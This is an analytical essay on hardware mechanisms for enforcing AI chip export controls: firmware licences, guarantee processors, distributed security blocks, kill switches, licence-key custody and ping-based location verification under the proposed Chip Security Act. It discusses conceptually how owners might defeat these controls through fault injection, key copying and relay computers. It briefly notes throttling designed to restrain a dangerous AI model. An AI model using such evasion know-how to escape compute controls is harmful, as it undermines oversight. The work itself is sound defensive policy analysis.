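Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal scheme for chips that already have secure boot. After start-up, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory. It counts clock cycles as the chip works and halts the chip when the licence's allowance runs out, until it finds another valid licence.

The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is just under six days of use at two billion cycles a second. Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop and could reach new and existing chips within a year.

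The scheme must stop owners from going back to older firmware that the manufacturer signed but that has no licence check. Rollback protection does this by storing a minimum version number that can only rise. NVIDIA's documentation lists this feature for the H100, so Petrie infers that the chip has suitable secure memory, though it isn't clear how much is free. If 100 one-time bits remain and each licence uses one, a chip with a three-year working life would need licences that last at least 11 days.

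Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version. A fault at the right point in start-up can let modified firmware run, as it did on the Xbox One, and modified firmware can ignore the licence. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Equipment prices have since fallen, which makes the first point much weaker, but the attacks could still be hard to repeat at that scale.

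A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because owners could exploit it on every chip without opening any. An update wouldn't fix chips whose owners refuse to install it. Petrie therefore recommends testing firmware independently before release and rewarding researchers who report flaws.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports firmware locks as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and says they are "not intended to achieve perfect security". A firmware licence could reduce that number even if a few smugglers learned to defeat it.

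### A guarantee processor on the data path

FlexHEG, the enclosure proposal, relies on a small "guarantee processor" sealed in with the accelerator. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the accelerator, so it can enforce rules even if the accelerator's internal workings are untrusted.

Guarantee processors could, for example, enforce a cap on cluster size. Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor requests approval of its partners, along with their public keys, from an outside authority. It then creates a random session key, sends it encrypted to those partners, and uses it to encrypt all the data it sends them. An accelerator outside the approved group can't read the data, so it can't usefully join the job.

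Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encryption takes 0.5% of an H100's computing capacity for traffic to the wider network, 3% for the fast links between nearby GPUs and 11% for traffic to memory. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much passing everything through the guarantee processor reduces performance.

Ansari also considers this design easier to harden than one spread across the chip, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. An attacker who compromised one guarantee processor could also read or forge messages from every accelerator that sends it data, because each accelerator uses one session key for all its partners. Petrie and Aarne suggest extra signatures to limit forgery. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, which would protect against a backdoor in one but not in two.

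The rules a chip enforces can change after it is sold. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the processor accept an update only if enough authorised parties have signed it. A chip that goes without an update for, say, three months would stop working. Owners could always return to a permanently approved basic set of rules, such as a cap on cluster size, so that the signatories could not impose ever harsher ones. This protects owners, but it means a regulator can rely only on the basic rules.

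Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to leading designs. Replacing older chips in frontier AI development would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the replacement would be complete between 2030 and 2034, well after Petrie and Aarne's target of 2027. Modifying the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre would be quicker, but they warn that attackers may find add-on hardware easier to separate from the accelerator.

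### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove the single point of failure by scattering thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each block does a small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only while it has permission:

1. The block generates a fresh random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licence issuer.
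2. The issuer signs a licence for that number with its private key.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. It has 128 bits, so repeats are extremely unlikely. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, the chance that the next number would match any earlier one would be only about one in 10^25. The random number also makes it harder to stockpile licences, because the issuer can't sign a number that the block hasn't generated yet.

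The chip stops working when licences stop arriving. Petrie chose this over an "off" command because an owner could block the command by disconnecting or shielding the chip.

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The other parts are small, so Petrie estimates that the whole block needs under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

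| | Firmware licence | Guarantee processor | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the rule | Existing firmware | A separate processor on the data path | Thousands of circuits within the chip |
| What an attacker must defeat | The start-up check or the licence code | The enclosure or the processor | Nearly every block, or something they share |
| Suitable for existing chips | Yes, if the manufacturer helps | Partly, through add-on hardware | No |
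| Repairs after sale | Firmware update | Update signed by several parties | None to the blocks themselves |

### One chance in 10^46, or nine in ten

In computer security, a defender usually has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Petrie argues that putting thousands of blocks on a chip reverses this, because the attacker has to get past block after block without damaging the chip.

The arithmetic looks overwhelming. If an attack on one block works nine times in ten, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of defeating 1,000 blocks is

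0.9^1,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^−46.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the attack is.

| Chance of defeating one block | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | About 10^−46 | About 10^−458 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | About 10^−44 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

But identical blocks share the same design flaws. If one flaw lets a single action defeat every block, and that action works nine times in ten, the attacker's chance of defeating the whole chip is back to nine in ten. The same would be true of every other chip with that design.

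Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a flaw exists and that somebody finds it. The overall chance of a successful attack is then

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9^1,000 ≈ 0.9%.

The second term is too small to matter, and adding another 9,000 blocks would leave the answer at 0.9%. Once a chip has enough blocks to defeat unreliable attacks, the only way to make it much safer is to reduce the chance of a shared flaw. The blocks share a circuit layout, signature algorithm, power supply and factory, among other things. A change at the factory could weaken every block.

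The calculation also assumes that a single working lock is enough to stop the chip. Manufacturers often design GPUs to work with some faulty parts switched off. If a chip with 1,000 blocks could do useful work with 100 of them halted, an attacker who defeats nine blocks in ten on average would succeed about half the time. Petrie recommends checking the layout to make sure several blocks control each route through the chip.

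Finally, the figure of 10^−46 holds only if the attacker gets one attempt per block. If failed attempts did no harm and successes were permanent, defeating 1,000 blocks would take only about 1,111 attempts on average. Petrie proposes placing the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a botched attempt to alter them is likely to ruin the chip. The most common tools for editing circuits are also too coarse for the tiny features of modern accelerators. Both points are plausible, but only tests on real chips could show how many attempts an attacker would get.

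### Is there room for the protections?

Ansari writes that the budget of 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side-channel attacks. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests these protections use considerable space and power.

A chip probably has room for these protections. If they made each block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would use about 2.5% of an H100's transistors, and 1,000 would use 0.25%. Extra blocks don't fix shared flaws, so a designer would do better to build 1,000 well-protected blocks than 10,000 minimal ones.

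The side-channel part of Ansari's objection also doesn't apply to Petrie's main design, because a block that only checks signatures holds a public key and no secrets that such an attack could steal. The block would still need protection against injected faults.

The objection is stronger against Petrie's answer to shared flaws, which is to mix several kinds of block on each chip:

- One kind replaces the random number with a permanent counter, in case the random number generator is faulty. Daily licences for five years would use about 2,000 one-time memory bits per block.
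- Another replaces public-key signatures with a secret key that the block shares with the issuer.
- A third uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal the 50 that the block asks for. After about 100 licences over five years, half the bits could be public. Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of a licence would then take about a year at one guess per second.

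The last two store secrets on the chip, so they need the side-channel protection that the main design can mostly do without. Petrie would give each block its own secret, so that stealing one wouldn't unlock the other blocks.

Using different kinds of block could help a great deal. If a chip had four kinds, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all four were flawed would be one in 100 million. The real chance would be higher because the same company might design all four, and the same factory would make them. But variety also gives the chip more ways to fail. If each kind had a 1% chance of a design mistake that blocks legitimate use, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 4%.

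### When the locks stop honest owners

A chip that depends on every block also stops when any block breaks. Suppose that each block wrongly stops its part of the chip at a rate of 0.01 FIT, or one failure in 100 billion hours. With 10,000 blocks, the rate for the whole chip is 100 FIT. Over five years, a million chips would have

1,000,000 × 43,800 hours × 100 / 1,000,000,000 = 4,380 false stops.

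That is ten times as many failures as the single licence check would have at 10 FIT, but these failures block use rather than allow it. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have a false stop about every four days. At the Llama 3 rate, the same cluster would have two ordinary interruptions an hour, so operators would hardly notice the false stops.

A rate of 0.01 FIT is far below the strictest automotive limit of 10 FIT, but it may be realistic for such a small circuit. Hardware problems in Meta's 32,000-GPU job amounted to about 9,400 FIT per GPU. One block has about one two-millionth of an H100's transistors, so its proportional share of that rate would be 0.005 FIT. This is a rough guide, because many of the failures occurred in memory and other parts. If each block only just met the automotive limit, the same cluster would have ten false stops an hour.

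Tolerating a few broken blocks would nearly eliminate random false stops. If a chip could work with any ten of its 10,000 blocks halted, an attacker who defeats nine in ten would still have almost no chance of getting it to run. The hard part is designing a chip that can work without any given ten blocks but not without many more.

Design mistakes are a bigger danger than random failures because they could stop every chip at once. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but argues that chip designers already manage this risk in the many other ready-made circuits they use.

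A power cut could also cause trouble, because each block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then need a billion new licences. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup if the network fails. Long licences would help during a network failure, but not if the chips also lost power. The firmware design handles power loss better because a chip can store several unused licences.

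### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A false alarm does less harm if it only slows the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) calls a complete shutdown a single point of failure and proposes restricting the chip's fast internal memory instead. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. Some restrictions mainly slowed reading the prompt, while others mainly slowed writing the answer.

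They aim to restrain a dangerous AI model, which can attack a chip only through software. They allow for a human attacker with physical access but assume that nobody can alter the circuits on the chip. A regulator can't make that assumption if it suspects the chip's owner.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, goes further towards a working device by describing a kill switch in circuit-level code for two small GPU designs. In tests of that code, the switch accepted genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. The abstract doesn't mention any physical attacks on the switch.

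Forzani's switch acts when a command arrives, whereas Petrie's blocks act when licences stop arriving. Forzani's switch is therefore less likely to stop an honest owner's chip by mistake, but it is also less useful against an owner who controls the chip's connections, because that owner can block the command and keep the chip running.

The flexHEG team has also worked on a prototype, which Petrie and colleagues planned to build from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. These projects can show that the logic works and how much it costs, but not whether a finished device would withstand an attacker in a laboratory.

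### Who holds the keys?

All of these licensing schemes depend on a private key that never enters the chip. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies similar licences to AI agents, argues that whoever holds this key is the real governing authority. Someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences that all the locks on the chip would accept. If every copy of the key were lost, chips would stop as their licences ran out, and nobody could restart them.

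Petrie proposes splitting the authority among several parties, keeping secure backups and using different keys for different batches of chips. Choosing how many signatures to require involves a trade-off. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and each key has an independent 1% chance per year of being stolen and the same chance of being lost.

| Signatures required | Yearly chance that thieves can issue licences | Yearly chance that nobody can |
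|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

Requiring signatures from three of five keyholders is the best balance against accidents and theft, but keyholders might refuse to sign for political reasons. If all five signatures are required, any one government can switch off everybody's chips by refusing. If three are required, three governments would have to refuse together, which makes abuse harder but doesn't prevent a majority from using the key against a rival.

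The volume of signing is another problem. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks and each block needed two licences a day, the issuer would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second. Unless one signature could cover many blocks, the keys would have to be in constant use on connected machines. The security modules that banks use are well suited to protecting keys in use, but attackers have broken into some through their software.

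### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA argues that kill switches create "single points of failure" and would help hackers. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip introduced by the US government in 1993 that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA says the backdoor also damaged users' trust. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that when NVIDIA published this argument, it was under pressure from some American lawmakers, who wanted controls in its chips, and from Chinese officials, who alleged that the chips already had backdoors.

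NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off. Part of the argument also doesn't apply to Petrie's designs. NVIDIA objects to secret backdoors and to controls that act without the user's knowledge, but flexHEG's design would be published, and the owner of a chip with security blocks would deliver the licences.

The objection that licensing creates a single point of failure is much stronger. Thousands of blocks remove that weakness from the chip, but the licence issuer becomes a single point of failure instead. NVIDIA's firmware-signing key is already a valuable target, but an attacker who stole it would still have to get malicious firmware onto other people's GPUs to stop those GPUs. Under a licence scheme, an attacker could stop many chips just by keeping the issuer offline until their licences ran out.

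Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many countries would refuse to give a few chip-producing states so much power over them. Better engineering can't fully resolve that objection. A country that accepts the risk of having its chips disabled will want something in return, such as access to chips it couldn't otherwise buy or the same restrictions on its rivals.

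### Cryptography that nobody can replace

NVIDIA also calls a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This criticism became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

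Petrie's main security block uses ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm that isn't one of those standards. The announcement doesn't specify whether ECDSA is affected, but a large enough quantum computer could break it in any case. An attacker who could calculate the issuer's private key from its public key could then sign valid licences for every chip that used that public key. The security blocks would accept these licences while working as designed, and no update could fix them.

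Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. The agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). It also wants systems to have "crypto-agility", the ability to change algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A chip with its public key and algorithm built into the circuitry lacks that ability.

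Petrie had a good reason to hard-wire the key, since an attacker can't swap a key that nobody can change. A replaceable key would allow repairs, but anyone who controlled the replacement process would control the chip. FlexHEG's updates, which need several signatures, are a reasonable compromise as long as the algorithm that protects the updates is still secure.

A mix of block designs offers some protection without updates. Petrie recommends that some blocks use quantum-resistant algorithms and that others use no cryptography at all. If ECDSA were broken, these other blocks could still stop the chip, as long as there were enough of them and the chip couldn't work without them. Quantum-resistant blocks would probably be larger. Their licences would certainly be larger, because an ECDSA signature usually takes 64 bytes, while the smallest signature in ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature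 standard, takes 2,420.

Designers would have to choose the algorithms well before they knew how long those algorithms would stay secure. If adding the blocks takes one to four years and each chip then works for three, an algorithm chosen in December 2026 has to stay secure until at least the end of 2030, and possibly the end of 2033. Chips sold later would need it to stay secure for longer.

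## Can chip location checks be relied on to enforce export controls?

Location checks can help investigators find large smuggling operations, but they can't prove that every exported chip is where it should be. They are the governance mechanism closest to becoming law. In early December 2026, US congressional leaders were about to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location checks on exported AI chips.

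The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has had no reliable way to track a chip after its first export. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a reported deal that moved over 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He had earlier said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

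### Timing a reply

The leading method measures how quickly a chip answers a message, or "ping". A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a new random number, as in attestation. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange.

No signal can outrun light, which travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so if the exchange takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

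300 × t / 2 kilometres

from the landmark. A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres.

The true distance is usually much shorter. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables follow indirect routes, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took four milliseconds, a chip in the same building as the landmark could appear to be up to 600 kilometres away. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow network causes false alarms but doesn't help a smuggler pass the check.

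The delay an enforcer can tolerate depends on how far the landmark is from restricted territory. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 13 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan. A landmark in Hanoi, only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would need a reply within one millisecond to rule out China, which leaves almost no time for signing or network delays.

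Satellite navigation is far more precise than timing a chip's replies, but owners can feed a receiver false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that reply times are harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls. It recommends combining them with a central register of chips. Timing replies also works on existing hardware. Dorsey (2026), in the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA's H100.

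### The check locates the key

Because no signal travels faster than light, the time a reply takes limits how far away the device that signed it can be. If the private key exists only inside the chip, that device is the chip. A smuggler could move the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, and leave a computer behind to forward the landmark's messages, but forwarding would add at least 17 milliseconds to each exchange, so the replies would arrive late.

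If the smuggler has copied the key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the replies itself. They arrive on time with valid signatures, so the landmark can't detect that the chip has gone. More landmarks or better timing would not help, because the computer really is in Kuala Lumpur.

The value of the check therefore depends on how hard the key is to extract. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors, but have not reported a similar result for data-centre GPUs.

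Even if extraction is possible, its cost matters. In the earlier hypothetical, a chip-by-chip attack cost $1 million to develop and $10,000 per chip. Using it on the 8,000 chips that went to Russia would add about $81 million to a $300 million deal. That would reduce a smuggler's profits, but a state that badly wanted the chips might pay. The mass attack in the same hypothetical, at $10 million plus $10 per chip, would add only about 3% to the cost of the deal.

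### What CSET recommends

CSET's September 2026 assessment compared location methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favoured a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to investigate leads from the pings. It judged this more robust than other ways of locating chips remotely, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in for examination. Pings also cost less than physical inspections and become a better choice as the number of chips grows.

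CSET considers the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of serious shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention.

A chip may pass through several owners, each of whom could lose track of it or blame the next. CSET therefore recommends that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know where every chip should be and report any that are elsewhere. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This is sensible, since a chipmaker that discovers diversion may lose a customer.

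CSET proposes letting companies choose their own methods for checking chip location at first. After a test period, BIS could require the best methods or keep letting companies choose. The test period would produce evidence about which methods work, but it would also give smugglers time to find the companies with the weakest checks.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Act would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

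A July 2025 draft made clear how broad the term was. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certificates from an American company that keeps continuous, secure control of its chips;
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves.

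A narrower amendment from August 2025 required a mechanism "that permits location verification" within a year of enactment (House Rules Committee, 2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, this version would extend the deadline for a first mechanism from 180 days to one year. It would also give Commerce two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. Commerce would be allowed, but no longer obliged, to require any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate.

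Huizenga submitted another amendment in June 2026. It begins with an assessment of ways to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip (House Rules Committee, 2026). The word "accessed" matters because a company can use a chip over the internet without moving it.

In July, the Senate's defence bill was set to include the Act and two other measures against China's chip industry, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

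Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed and notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century. The Act will therefore probably become law, but negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December, and its requirements could still differ from the committee's version.

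### What the Act would demand of a chip

The March text allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, reads it as letting Commerce choose among them and accept just one. If so, an exporter could comply through periodic audits alone, without changing the chip. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

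The Act's central requirement is "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The verification only has to be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. The requirement sets no level of tamper resistance comparable to the FIPS levels for bank modules or the attack-potential scores for smart cards. A signing key in ordinary software might satisfy it, even though an owner could easily copy that key.

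The text deals with tampering mainly by requiring reports. Within a year, Commerce would have to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, with reasonable time allowed to check or repair the mechanism. The rule would also require reports of any evidence that someone tried to disable or spoof the mechanism.

If the Act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027. That is realistic for simple checks, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar's report for IAPS, describes several methods that regulators could introduce in about a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. With a working life of about three years, many chips sold under the first rules would be near retirement by then.

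### Is tracking infeasible?

The Act's sponsors said in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. Supporters also point to the scale of smuggling. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled NVIDIA Blackwell chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

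The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, gives a different account of NVIDIA's private view. In an MIT Technology Review interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. Foster also has a political interest in showing that his bill is practical.

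NVIDIA's later actions make Foster's account easier to believe. When NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for non-US neoclouds on 30 November, it said the tool already covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery. The tool estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) describes the new policy as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

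It is hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible when a tool is running on 100,000 GPUs. A fairer objection is that the tool is untested against smugglers, since its use by cooperative customers reveals little about how it would perform against them. When asked in 2025, NVIDIA would not elaborate on whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. The new requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a shell company that claims to be buying chips for its own use might avoid it.

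Honest companies have a reason to cooperate with location checks. In November 2026, BIS introduced rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia said his company would use the tool if it helped customers get approval, but worried that the extra checks would slow business with honest buyers.

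The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could make American chips easier to attack. The risk depends on the design. A function that only signs a random number adds little to the attestation that accelerators already perform, but software that collects detailed data from every server gives attackers more to exploit. A central register showing where the world's accelerators are would also be valuable to spies and thieves.

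### Missing replies, false replies and broken chips

A chip that does not respond to a location check may have been smuggled to Shenzhen, or it may be in storage awaiting repair. The table shows what an enforcer can infer from different results.

| Result | Possible causes | What an enforcer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | Fault, power cut, network problem, storage, blocked check or diversion | The location is unconfirmed |
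| Valid but late reply | Slow network or a distant chip | Little from one reply, more if even the fastest of many is late |
| Valid reply on time | Chip in the right area, or a copy of its key there | The key is in the right area |
| Invalid signature | Faulty chip or a failed forgery | The chip needs examination |
| Valid replies from two distant places at the same time | Copied key | Somebody has almost certainly tampered with the chip |
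| Owner produces a dead chip with the right identity | Ordinary failure or a failed attack | This chip is not in use elsewhere, though its key may be |

Late replies are often the easiest to resolve. The time a signal needs to cover a given distance is fixed, and congestion adds a delay that varies from minute to minute, so an enforcer can ping the chip many times and use the fastest reply.

A false reply is the most dangerous result because a well-made one looks exactly like a true reply. More pings won't expose it unless the real chip also answers from somewhere else. A physical inspection can expose it, because the inspector will find a computer that holds the chip's key but no chip. Once discovered, a false reply is the strongest evidence of wrongdoing, since random faults don't produce valid signatures.

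A broken chip should still be available to examine, so an owner who claims that 50 chips have failed can be asked to produce them. CSET's central register would list the identities to expect. A chip's reporting function can also break while the rest keeps working, in which case the chip sends no reports but is still training models, possibly at its approved site.

Missing replies are the hardest to interpret because they have so many innocent causes. Suppose that smugglers have diverted 1% of a million exported chips and that none of the diverted chips replies. Suppose also that 2% of the other 990,000 are silent on a given day. The chance that any particular silent chip has been diverted is

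10,000 / (10,000 + 19,800) ≈ 34%.

If owners get a month to restore contact and only 0.1% of the honest chips are still silent at the end, the chance rises to

10,000 / (10,000 + 990) ≈ 91%.

The waiting period in the March text is therefore useful to enforcers as well as fair to owners. It cuts the number of undiverted chips they would have to investigate from 19,800 to 990, but it also gives smugglers a month's head start. The likelihood that a silent chip has been diverted also depends on how common smuggling is. If smugglers had diverted only one chip in a thousand, a chip that was still silent after a month would be about equally likely to have been diverted or not.

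### Catching a shipment or catching every chip

Missed location checks are much stronger evidence of smuggling when they involve many chips from the same buyer. The smuggler in the Malaysian case that CNAS described bought 2,400 chips. If 0.1% of legitimately held chips fail to respond for a month, a batch that size should include two or three such failures. A smuggler could pass off two smuggled chips as ordinary failures, but 200 would stand out. A fire or a long network failure could also stop a whole site from responding, but inspectors could confirm that with one visit.

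A smuggler who can copy keys could leave behind a computer that answers location checks for each missing chip. But this works only if copying the keys rarely destroys a chip. If it destroyed one in five, 480 of the 2,400 chips would stop responding, about 200 times the expected number. The owner could show inspectors the dead chips, but would have trouble explaining why so many had failed or why they had marks of tampering.

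Location checks can help detect large-scale diversion even if some attackers defeat them. For this to work, copying the chips' keys in bulk must be expensive, and inspectors must follow up when chips unexpectedly stop responding. Existing hardware may already make bulk copying expensive enough, but only independent attacks on the chips could show how expensive it would be.

A rule that no chip may ever reach a forbidden country would be far harder to enforce. One copied key would be enough to defeat it, and investigators would have to trace every chip that stopped responding, including those lost or scrapped. No tamper-resistant hardware available today can guarantee that level of enforcement against a state.

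Even a perfect location check would miss some of the uses that export controls are meant to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The location is the same in both cases, so enforcers would need customer records and rules on remote access to tell them apart.

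A location check also leaves a diverted chip running. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip can connect. That could make smuggled chips much less useful, but it would make grace periods for missing replies harder to allow. A reporting system can give an honest owner a month to repair a connection while the chip keeps working, but under a licensing system the same grace period would also let a smuggler use the chip for a month.
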